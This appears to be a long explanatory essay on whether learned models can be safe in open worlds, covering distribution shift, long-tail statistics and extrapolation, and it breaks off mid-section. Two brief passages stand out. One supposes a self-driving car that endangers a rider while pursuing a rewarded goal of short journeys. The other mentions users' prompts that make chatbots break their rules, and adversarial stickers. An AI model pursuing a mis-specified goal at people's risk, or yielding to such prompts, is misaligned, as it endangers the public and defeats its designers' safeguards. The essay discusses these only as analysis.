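# Can statistical learning be made safe in environments that exceed any training set?

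## The claim that learned systems are unsafe in an open world

In machine learning, engineers supply a computer with examples instead of rules. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes those numbers until the function's outputs match the examples, which are called the training set. The resulting function is a learned model. Spam filters, speech recognition, chatbots and the camera systems of driverless cars all work this way. Every training set is finite, so learned systems in the open world keep encountering situations that their training sets lack. Some researchers hold that this makes the systems unsafe wherever a failure would be serious. Others expect more data, larger models or better engineering to solve this problem.

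A car might have a camera and a model that labels each object in view. To train the model, engineers gather a million street photographs and pay people to mark the cars, trucks, buses, bicycles, motorcycles and pedestrians. The model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random, so its first labels are worthless. A loss function scores how wrong the labels are. For each batch of photographs, the training algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes that change. A modern network has millions or billions of parameters, and training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training photographs would guarantee nothing about how the model labels new images on the road, according to the U.S. National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

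One morning the car meets a person standing upright on an electric unicycle, doing forty kilometres an hour. None of the million photographs shows an electric unicycle. The model can only output one of its six labels, quite possibly "pedestrian", since most of the picture is a standing person. The car then plans for something that moves at walking pace. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the underlying error the "closed set assumption". Training on cats and dogs, for example, builds in the assumption that no other classes exist, although the set of unknown classes is unlimited. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, as saying that such systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty".

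### What a test score is worth

A model with enough parameters can simply store the answers to its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence of anything. Engineers therefore keep some examples back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which the field turns. The trick has a precise justification, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out. On $n$ held-out photographs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the model $f$ has the empirical error

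$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The engineers want a different quantity, the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over everything the source of the photographs could ever yield. The first number is a sound estimate of the second on three conditions. The test photographs must have played no part in building the model. They must be independent draws from one and the same probability distribution. And there must be enough of them.

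Suppose the engineers held back 10,000 photographs and the model mislabels 300 of them, an error rate of 3 percent. The standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.17 percentage points, so the engineers can expect an error rate between roughly 2.7 and 3.3 percent on the next million photographs from the same source. They can predict this without understanding the inside of the network or having a theory of traffic, because the assumption of a shared distribution makes the held-out photographs a random sample of future ones.

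If the drives that filled the training set never passed a unicycle, the test photographs from those drives contain none either, so the score is 3 percent whether or not the model can handle unicycles. Engineers assume the examples come from some distribution, which they call the training distribution. Any difference between it and the situations met in use is a distribution shift, written $P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$.

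*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual names for several kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when low sun reduces the contrast in an image. In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change. Near a university, for example, a fifth of the traffic may be bicycles, though each bicycle looks the same as before. In a concept shift, the images stay the same but the right answer changes, for instance when a new law requires traffic to stop behind a bus with its lights flashing. A concept shift is hard to notice because nothing looks unusual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction. The unicycle is a new class of object, and *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) treats the appearance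 of a new class as a shift in its own right, one that in practice rarely occurs alone.

*When Environments Shift* (2026), which deals with vehicles and robots that must plan around other moving agents, states that collision-avoidance guarantees for the training distribution may no longer hold outside it. Some departures from that distribution are harmless, such as a lorry in a colour absent from every training photograph. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* denies that danger generally increases with distance from the training distribution. The worry is about situations that differ from the training examples in a way that matters for the right response. An open world is an environment that keeps producing kinds of object, event or behaviour absent from the training set. The National Academies contrast it with a closed world, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled. Their example of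 an open world is roads with novel obstacles and novel vehicles that behave in novel ways.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case against learned systems takes the following form.

1. An open world keeps producing situations the training set lacks.
2. A learned model is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on.
3. More data and larger models do not reduce the resulting failures enough.
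4. The model cannot be relied on to notice an unfamiliar situation and act cautiously.
5. The rest of the system cannot make up for this.

Therefore learned systems are unsafe in an open world wherever failures are grave.

The conclusion needs all five premises. In the case of the unicycle, somebody invents it (1), and the model mislabels it (2). Another million photographs might contain three unicycles or none (3). The model might assign the label "pedestrian" with high confidence, so that nothing prompts the car to slow down (4). But the car may also have radar, which can detect a solid object approaching at forty kilometres an hour however the model labels it. The fifth premise is therefore a separate claim, and a person can accept the first four and still be willing to ride in the car.

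The second and third premises are vague. The second is usually stated as the claim that learned models are good at interpolation, predicting at points that lie among the training examples, and poor at extrapolation, predicting at points beyond them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this a "folk-theory", and the exact meaning of "among" is disputed. The third premise is vague because of the word "enough". The National Academies write that there is no perfect safety; a system counts as safe when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, falls below what society tolerates. That level varies by application. Engineers grade safety functions from 1, which could suffice for the traffic lights at a junction, to 4, which an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need. The same model with the same failures could therefore satisfy the third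 premise in one application and refute it in another.

### A strong version and a moderate one

People who defend the argument differ over how strongly they state the third premise. Tsimenidis (2020) states the strong version in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of the critic Gary Marcus's case against deep learning. In an open-ended system, Tsimenidis writes, "no amount of training data will be adequate", because more data only widens the range of interpolation. Tsimenidis reasons that training examples are finite and fill a bounded region, while the space of possible situations is infinite, so a model fails outside the region it has seen unless the function to be learned is very simple or periodic.

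The step from "infinite" to "inadequate" needs more support. Safety depends on how likely a car is to meet a kind of vehicle missing from its training set, and that chance can be minute on any given trip even if infinitely many kinds are missing. Later evidence also counts against the most pessimistic readings. Tsimenidis wrote in 2020 that self-driving cars had come no nearer to full autonomy in cities. Carchidi, also a sceptic, describes driverless Waymo taxis at work in San Francisco in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), although some froze in the street when a power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights.

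The moderate version of the claim is that existing methods alone are not enough. It allows that some future method might be, and that a learned model might do well as one part of a larger design. Its leading statement is the National Academies study, from a committee chaired by George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the study, the best computer vision algorithm labels 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. But safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, commonly have to reach an error rate of one in a billion. The National Academies write that this gap "cannot be bridged by existing ML methods alone".

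Their first chapter goes a little further and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", which is close to the strong version. The committee accepts the first premise of the five-premise argument, and accepts the next three for machine learning as it stood, but it rejects the fifth and so does not draw the argument's conclusion. Instead, it asks engineers for layered designs in which other parts catch the model's mistakes. Carchidi, who discusses the study for a Washington policy institute, is less hopeful about learning itself. Carchidi thinks benchmark scores have risen without a matching rise in reliability, and that a model fit for such work would have to be consistent as well as accurate, giving the same output for the same input. Carchidi wants public money for systems that combine learned networks with older rule-based methods.

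### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The two numbers have become the usual shorthand for the moderate case. The ImageNet competition used about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and scored an entry by whether the right label was among its five best guesses. By that measure, a trained human errs about 5 percent of the time, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the winning entry of 2017 erred 2.25 percent of the time. The National Academies took their 97.0 percent from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), where it is also a five-guess score. The same model was right 84.3 percent of the time when allowed only one guess, which is closer to the position of a car that must decide whether to brake. The 97.0 percent figure is therefore not recent, is not the best five-guess score, and makes the model look more accurate than it is.

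The ImageNet benchmark also counts some correct answers as errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its validation images and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images fitted several labels.

The larger difficulty is that the figures don't share a unit. The 97 percent is a rate per image. The National Academies give one in a billion without a unit, and Frueh interprets it as a system that is free of error 99.9999999 percent of the time. In aviation, where the figure is standard, it is a rate per hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on its rules for airliner systems, says that any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour.

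No fixed factor converts the 3 percent into a figure comparable with one in a billion, so dividing the first by the second, which gives thirty million, is meaningless. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and at 3 percent the model would mislabel 1,080 of them. If those errors fell at random, nearly all would be harmless, because the pictures a tenth of a second before and after would correct them. But the model may mislabel the unicycle in every picture for as long as it is in view, and a hundred errors then make a single event, possibly a fatal one.

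According to Dietterich, whom Frueh quotes, machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers have cared about the worst case. The aviation figure illustrates this difference. The one-in-a-billion requirement does not apply to one component working alone, because the FAA also tells designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic.

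The study's findings have two limits. The committee looked at physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and did not focus on purely digital ones such as chatbots. It also describes its work as a snapshot of knowledge at the end of 2024 and warns that new methods are likely to appear, so its claim about "existing methods" may not apply to later ones.

Opponents of this claim doubt the third premise most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) grants that nobody can design by hand every scenario the real world contains, and proposes training agents on an endless stream of new challenges so that they get better at handling unfamiliar tasks. Other opponents trust in large datasets and large models, or in the engineering around the model.

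### What "safe" and "open-ended" mean

In all five premises, "safe" means free of accidents caused by incompetence, as when the car hits the rider because its model misclassified the unicycle as a pedestrian. "Safe" can also mean free of harm from the competent pursuit of a wrong aim. Suppose the car identifies the unicycle at once and predicts its path to the centimetre, then cuts across it with a hand's breadth to spare, because training rewarded short journeys and did not penalize frightening people. More photographs of unicycles would not help, and better prediction might make the manoeuvre more frequent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, between robustness under changed conditions and having an appropriate objective.

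The National Academies limit "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment, leaving aside a broader "AI safety" that includes privacy, fairness and economic inequality. This definition sorts harms by kind, whereas the distinction between incompetence and wrong aims sorts them by cause, and either cause can lead to physical harm.

"Open-ended" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can describe an environment, such as city streets, or an AI system that itself explores without end. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, define the second as a system that continuously generates artifacts that are novel and learnable for an observer. A program that kept inventing new vehicles would be an example. They worry that nobody can foresee what such a program will produce next. The car's model invents nothing, and its parameters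 may not have changed since it left the factory. The novelty it has to handle comes from its surroundings, in this case the unicycle that someone built.

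## Does the world always exceed the training set?

The first premise, that an open world keeps producing situations the training set lacks, is true almost by definition. We need to test whether streets and hospitals are open in this sense, how often new situations arise there, and how much they matter.

### Four ways the world outruns the data

Some situations are missing from a training set only because they are rare. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, imagines someone recording the results of a million Powerball tickets to learn what tickets pay. About one ticket in 292 million wins the grand prize, so there is only about a 0.3 percent chance that the record includes a grand prize. A model fitted to that record would probably treat the grand prize as impossible. Koopman calls a severe crash an inverse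 lottery win, rare on any given mile and more important than all the ordinary miles around it. More data would help here, in principle, because the missing cases come from the same distribution as the others.

Other situations are missing from a training set because they did not exist when the data was collected. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives as examples the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric board, and COVID-19 in chest X-rays. No collection of X-rays from 2018, however large, could have included COVID-19. Dietterich distinguishes the "modeled universe", which a system can represent, from the "known universe" of its designers and the unbounded "possible universe" beyond. In one of Dietterich's projects, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater insects, and the resulting classifier was about 90 percent accurate on those groups. But the world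 has about 76,000 species of freshwater insect, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. Biologists already knew about most of what was missing, so collecting more widely could have narrowed that gap. Dietterich thinks that foundation models, large models trained on as much data as their makers can find, bring the modeled universe close to the known one, but the Onewheel was outside both until somebody invented it.

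A training set also goes out of date when familiar cases become more or less common. According to the National Academies, statistical learning reaches a low overall error partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 1 percent of common cases and 30 percent of rare ones, and the rare ones make up 1 percent of the total. Its overall error is about 1.3 percent. If the rare cases grow to a fifth of the total, the error rises to 6.8 percent, even though every case is of a kind found in the training set. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

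Finally, people react to the system. Researchers have fooled computer vision in the real world with stickers, and the National Academies report that accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks, had not risen much above 70 percent. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) points to users who keep inventing prompts that make chatbots break their own rules. It adds that language models fill the web with pages, to which people and other programs then adjust. Past frequencies are a poor guide to an attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who finds a sticker pattern that works may put it on every stop sign in a town next week, even if it appears in none of a billion earlier photographs.

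*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) offers a more general reason to expect a shortfall. An agent that is part of its environment must have less capacity than the environment, which contains the agent and everything else. The paper builds on the "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, who conclude that such an agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one fixed solution. This argument shows that every model leaves out part of the world, but not that the missing part matters for the task. A thermostat, for example, can heat a house well enough while representing almost nothing about it.

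### The chance that the next case is new

For cases that are merely rare, statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, recount. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the expected share of future cases that belong to kinds unseen in $n$ draws is

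$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n,$$

because each kind contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that all $n$ draws missed it. Nobody knows the $p_k$. The Good-Turing estimate avoids them by using only the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, $K_1$:

$$\hat{M}_n = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a fleet of cars logs 100,000 encounters with other road users, and engineers sort these into 400 kinds, 200 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log is 200/100,000, or one in 500. A car that passes 1,000 road users a day would average two such encounters.

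To see why this works, suppose we remove each record from the log in turn and check whether the remaining 99,999 contain another of its kind. In exactly 200 cases they don't, because that kind appears only once. Each of those records would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log, and the next encounter should be of a new kind about as often, or roughly 200 times in 100,000.

The same counts can predict how many new kinds more driving would reveal. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that when frequencies follow a power law, the ratio of kinds seen once ($K_1$) to all kinds seen estimates $\alpha$, which measures how heavy the tail is. Here $\alpha$ is 200/400, or 0.5. Doubling the driving should then reveal about 166 more kinds, from $K_1(2^\alpha - 1)/\alpha$, but the unseen share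 would fall only from 0.2 to about 0.14 percent.

These calculations assume that the draws are independent and that the distribution stays fixed. Traffic violates the first assumption. If the fleet drives past one rally of fifty electric unicycles, the log contains fifty sightings, and the unicycle no longer counts as a kind seen once, although the fleet met it on a single occasion. The second assumption excludes next year's inventions, changing habits and deliberate attacks. The estimate therefore covers only surprises that are already possible but rare, and the true rate of surprises may be higher.

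Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate the unseen share to within any desired percentage of its true size for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the unseen share is 40 percent larger in one than in the other. The Good-Turing estimate succeeds for heavy-tailed distributions but fails for some in which the frequencies fall quickly, for instance by half from each kind to the next. An engineer who relies on it therefore needs some prior reason to believe that the tail is heavy.

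### How slowly a long tail shrinks

If the world contained a fixed number of equally common kinds of case, a training set would soon include them all. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind as about $e^{-n/m}$ for $m$ kinds and $n$ examples. With 1,000 kinds, every 2,300 more examples cut that chance tenfold, and after 20,000 examples it is about two in a billion.

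A long tail consists of many kinds that are each rare but together are not. The usual model ranks the kinds from the most common to the least and lets the frequency of the kind at rank $r$ fall as $r^{-s}$. With $s = 2$, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. After $n$ examples, the unseen kinds are mostly those with a probability below about $1/n$, which are the ones ranked beyond roughly $n^{1/s}$. Adding up the frequencies beyond that rank gives

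$$M_n \propto n^{-(1-1/s)}.$$

With $s = 2$, the unseen share falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data. With $s = 1.2$, it falls as $n^{-1/6}$, and the same reduction takes a million times as much. To cut the share from 0.2 to 0.02 percent, the fleet would have to log 10 million encounters if $s = 2$ and 100 billion if $s = 1.2$.

The exponent therefore determines whether collecting more data is practical, but the evidence about it for roads is indirect. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a power law with one or two parameters fits the tail of risky driving behaviour in datasets from several continents, for both human and automated drivers. But that study measures how extreme the behaviour becomes, and a street with a heavy tail of hard braking could still have few kinds of vehicle.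 *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) states that if the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much.

### Learning a rare case takes more data than seeing it

So far a kind has counted as covered once it appears in the data, but a model may need many more examples before it responds correctly. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers an explanation. The essay criticizes end-to-end imitation learning, in which one network learns to drive by copying recordings of human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's company, Mobileye, sells a rival approach to self-driving, and the essay ends with a link to it.

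The analysis uses a small artificial problem. Nine tenths of the examples are of one common type, which has two equally right answers, just as a driver may pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The data show only the answer that one driver happened to choose. The remaining tenth consists of many rare cases, each with a single right answer, and their frequencies follow a power law. A network with one hidden layer learns from these examples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters step by step.

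Suppose the network already gives the two common answers equal probability, which is correct. Each new recording still pushes its parameters towards whichever answer that driver chose. These pushes cancel on average, but they add up to a random drift that grows with the square root of the number of training steps $T$. A rare case with probability $p$ pushes consistently in one direction, with a total force of about $pT$. In a problem with $d$ input dimensions, the drift along that direction is about $\sqrt{T/d}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

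$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare case only when this ratio reaches some constant, which takes at least on the order of $1/(d\,p^2)$ steps. A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times the training, although it would appear as many times in only ten times the data. Combined with a power law, this scaling makes the tail shrink far more slowly, as the following comparison shows.

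| Exponent $s$ of the tail | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold | Data needed to cut the unlearned share tenfold, in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 1.2 | 1 million times | 1 trillion times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that merely collecting more data brings diminishing returns, not that end-to-end learning cannot work. They believe the same effect explains the slow gains described by scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as data or computing power grows.

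Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's result depends heavily on how they set up the problem. They let the right answers to the rare cases be arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help with any other. On a road, a driver who has learned to brake for a fallen ladder has also learned most of what to do about a fallen wardrobe. They also show the network every example at its natural frequency, whereas engineers can repeat rare examples more often. Their derivation demonstrates a weakness of one training method on one kind of problem, not the "fundamental information-theoretic limits" they write of. Each rare case has one fixed answer, so a program that stored examples in a table could give the right answer after a single example. They conjecture that deeper networks would do worse still, but offer no proof.

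### A future without probabilities

All this mathematics assumes a fixed list of kinds with fixed probabilities. Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning is fragile partly because it habitually starts from such assumptions. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where probabilities can be measured, and uncertainty, where they can't. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who illustrate uncertainty with the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention, because anyone who could describe that event would already have invented the wheel.

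Lehman and colleagues find the closed-world assumption throughout the field's standard definitions. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, assumes that future cases come from the training distribution. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually assumes that the agent will work in the environment where it trained. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

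$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots,$$

with $\gamma$ a little below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps ahead has about 0.004 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the agent is practically indifferent to it. Meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly, relaxes one assumption by making another. The researcher now has to choose a distribution of tasks, and the system has no particular reason to cope with a task outside it.

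Optimising hard under these assumptions can make matters worse. An airliner that carries exactly enough fuel to reach its destination has a slight advantage on ordinary days, but it can't divert if the airport closes. Lehman and colleagues think that an agent rewarded only for its performance in situations its designers anticipated will tend to give up such safety margins.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. Although they had not evolved there, they spread, displaced native species and clogged water pipes. By comparison, Lehman and colleagues call it "exceedingly ambitious" to train a self-driving car only on American roads and release it in Britain. They attribute evolution's success to several conditions that work together. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms,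 each in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Each species' adaptations create new conditions for other species. Only the lineages that cope persist, with no time limit on the test, and mutation can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter", and the usual practice in machine learning "anticipate-and-train".

The comparison reveals a real gap in the definitions, but it is weaker evidence that a better engineering method exists. Zebra mussels are famous because they survived the ballast tanks, and we rarely hear of species that died there. Evolution also filters by letting failures die, and even trilobites, which flourished for more than 200 million years, are extinct. A taxi company cannot risk passengers' lives to find out which designs fail. It could run such tests in simulation, and Lehman and colleagues suggest using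 language models to invent unusual scenarios that would screen out fragile agents, though they admit that training on these scenarios would still rely on anticipation. They also grant that scaling has proved "incredibly powerful" and that a very broad training set captures a great deal of useful behaviour without addressing Knightian uncertainty.

### How much of the excess matters

Most new things, like the lorry in an unfamiliar colour, do not need a new response. A car could handle even the unicycle rider reasonably well under a broad category such as "person moving at the speed of a bicycle". The unseen share therefore depends on how finely someone divides the world. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from body-worn motion sensors. They count a kind as covered only when it has some minimum number of examples. They first sorted a public dataset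 into 14 activities, such as walking, then divided these into 44 kinds by the tilt of the sensor, and into 78 by the intensity of movement. The share of cases in kinds below the minimum grew with each division. With a still finer scheme and a different set of recordings, about 95 percent of cases fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues found the same 95 percent in hospital records and take it as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. But the hospital data had only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, so thin coverage was to be expected. Their own remedy supports the objection, because merging conditions that call for the same treatment shrinks the blind spot.

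Merging different cases is only safe if the engineers know which differences are harmless. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom that combines features of several edible ones. A model that classifies by resemblance would label it edible, though a sensible person would not eat it.

New situations may also consist of known parts. A driver doesn't learn the astronomical number of possible street scenes one at a time. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies this with artificial data in which rules expand a label into smaller and smaller parts, much as a grammar builds a sentence. A grammar with 25 labels, three levels of rules, two parts per rule and 25 equally common rules for each symbol generates about 150 billion different inputs. By the formula the paper uses, a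 deep network can learn all the rules from roughly 390,000 examples, or one in every 390,000 possible inputs. Counting unseen combinations therefore greatly overstates how much remains to be learned.

The long-tail problem returns if some of the rules are rare. When Cagnetta and colleagues gave the rules power-law frequencies, the error in assigning labels eventually fell at the same slow rate as the unseen share in Hutter's model, because one unfamiliar part can make the whole answer wrong. But in predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the task on which language models train, the data's layered structure determined the overall rate of improvement, and the rare rules affected only the details. So the objection is stronger for text prediction than for classification, to the extent that artificial grammars resemble either.

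Known parts can also combine in a way that changes the right response. Koopman describes a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without teaching this difference.

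Engineers can keep out some novelty by restricting a system to an operating domain, a stated range of conditions in which it may work. But the National Academies note that new objects, vehicles and diseases also appear inside such domains. For example, a car restricted to mapped streets in dry weather avoids snow but may still encounter an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a unicycle.

People also face an open world with finite experience. "Humans have edge cases too," Koopman writes, so the first premise is no argument for preferring a human driver. Koopman thinks people cope partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate beyond what they have seen, and partly because they sense that something is wrong and reduce the danger while they work out what to do. A driver who has never seen an electric unicycle can still see that the rider is moving too fast for a pedestrian, and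 slow down.

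## Interpolation, extrapolation and what learned models do

The second premise, that a learned model is reliable only in situations like its training examples, owes much of its appeal to an experiment with very small networks. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks to compute the identity function, $f(x) = x$, by copying strings of ten binary digits. Each network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 possible strings learned to copy every one.

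Marcus then trained the network on even numbers only. In binary, an even number ends in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. The network failed on odd numbers. Given a string of ones, it changed the last 1 to a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults whom Marcus tested informally on a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

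### Why the last digit stayed at zero

The failure follows from the way the training algorithm, backpropagation, adjusts the weights, which are the numbers on the connections between units. For the weight from hidden unit $a$ to output unit $j$, the change is

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta\,(t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1-o_j)\,h_a,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_j$ the correct digit, $o_j$ the unit's present output and $h_a$ the activity of the hidden unit. The formula contains nothing about the other nine output units. Their correct digits were sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so their weights came to follow the input. For the last output unit the correct digit was always 0. Every change pushed its output down, and it ended up producing 0 whatever the input. The last input unit had a similar problem. A weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it leads from, and this unit was never active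 in training, so its weights kept their random starting values.

The network's answer is consistent with its data, because "copy the number" and "copy the number, but subtract one if it is odd" fit the even numbers equally well. Marcus calls the answer a "perfectly reasonable induction". Something other than the examples must lead a learner to the first rule instead of the second.

More examples of the same kind would not teach a network to generalize to new words. Marcus argues that a network trained to complete sentences like "a rose is a rose" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Some examples of another kind did not help either. Marcus first taught a network to copy all ten digits, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still could not reverse the odd ones.

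A different network design can help. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the task with five digits and found that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, generalises to odd numbers. Whatever it learns about copying the first four digits also applies to the fifth. Marcus had anticipated designs that copy one digit at a time, and regards them as symbolic rules built out of network parts. That classification matters to a theory of the mind, which was Marcus's subject, but for safety the important point is that the engineers built in the assumption that all positions work alike, which was correct for this task. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find the task easy because the match between input and output positions is obvious to them, and that other tasks have no such match.

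Networks that handle ordinary numbers also extrapolate in ways that depend on their design and may not suit the task. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. Errors rose steeply outside the training range, but less so in networks whose units responded almost linearly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that simple networks extended linear functions correctly beyond the training range, but extended the absolute-value function correctly only with some settings.

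Marcus concluded more broadly in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that networks of this sort memorise examples and interpolate within the cloud of points around them, and that systems without solid ways of going beyond that cloud "cannot be trusted in open-ended domains". Marcus extended the criticism to large language models in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. Whether the criticism carries over from a ten-digit network to these models depends on what "within the cloud" means.

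### Inside the convex hull

The geometric definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training examples. If the examples were nails in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation otherwise.

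They rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose $N$ examples come uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside their hull tends to

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d, \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d. \end{cases}$$

For $d = 100$, the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion examples. For $d = 200$, it is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how quickly the requirement grows. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every example in at least one direction. A line has only two directions, but 100-dimensional space has so many that a new point almost always exceeds every example in one of them.

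Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, because photographs are not uniform draws from a ball. Each ImageNet image in their study consists of 150,528 numbers. When they used only a few pixels, many test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but the share dropped exponentially as they added pixels and was negligible long before they used the whole image. They then tried the internal representation of a trained ResNet18 network, which summarises each image in 512 numbers. The following table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull when they used 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers, chosen at random.

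| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that image models in use are practically always extrapolating in this sense. Many of these models perform very well, so a point's position relative to the hull does not predict whether a model will get it right. For example, if the training examples lie close together around a circle, their hull is the polygon that joins them. A new point on the circle falls just outside the polygon, but it should be easy to predict because it has a near neighbour on either side.

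This result does not undermine Marcus's argument, because Marcus never used the hull. Strings of ten binary digits are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others, so any number left out of the training set is outside the hull, whether it is even or odd. Yet Marcus told Hoffmann that the networks could handle some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Marcus's 1998 definition separates these cases. It places an input within the "training space" if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training. Odd numbers fall outside that space because they end in 1, and no training example had a 1 in the last place.

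But Marcus's definition is hard to apply to camera images. The electric unicycle is within the training space if the features are pixel values, because every shade in its picture has appeared at every position before, but outside it if the features are types of vehicle. Marcus acknowledges that the boundary depends on how the designer represents the input, but a network that learns from photographs forms its own representation.

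### Where the examples are dense

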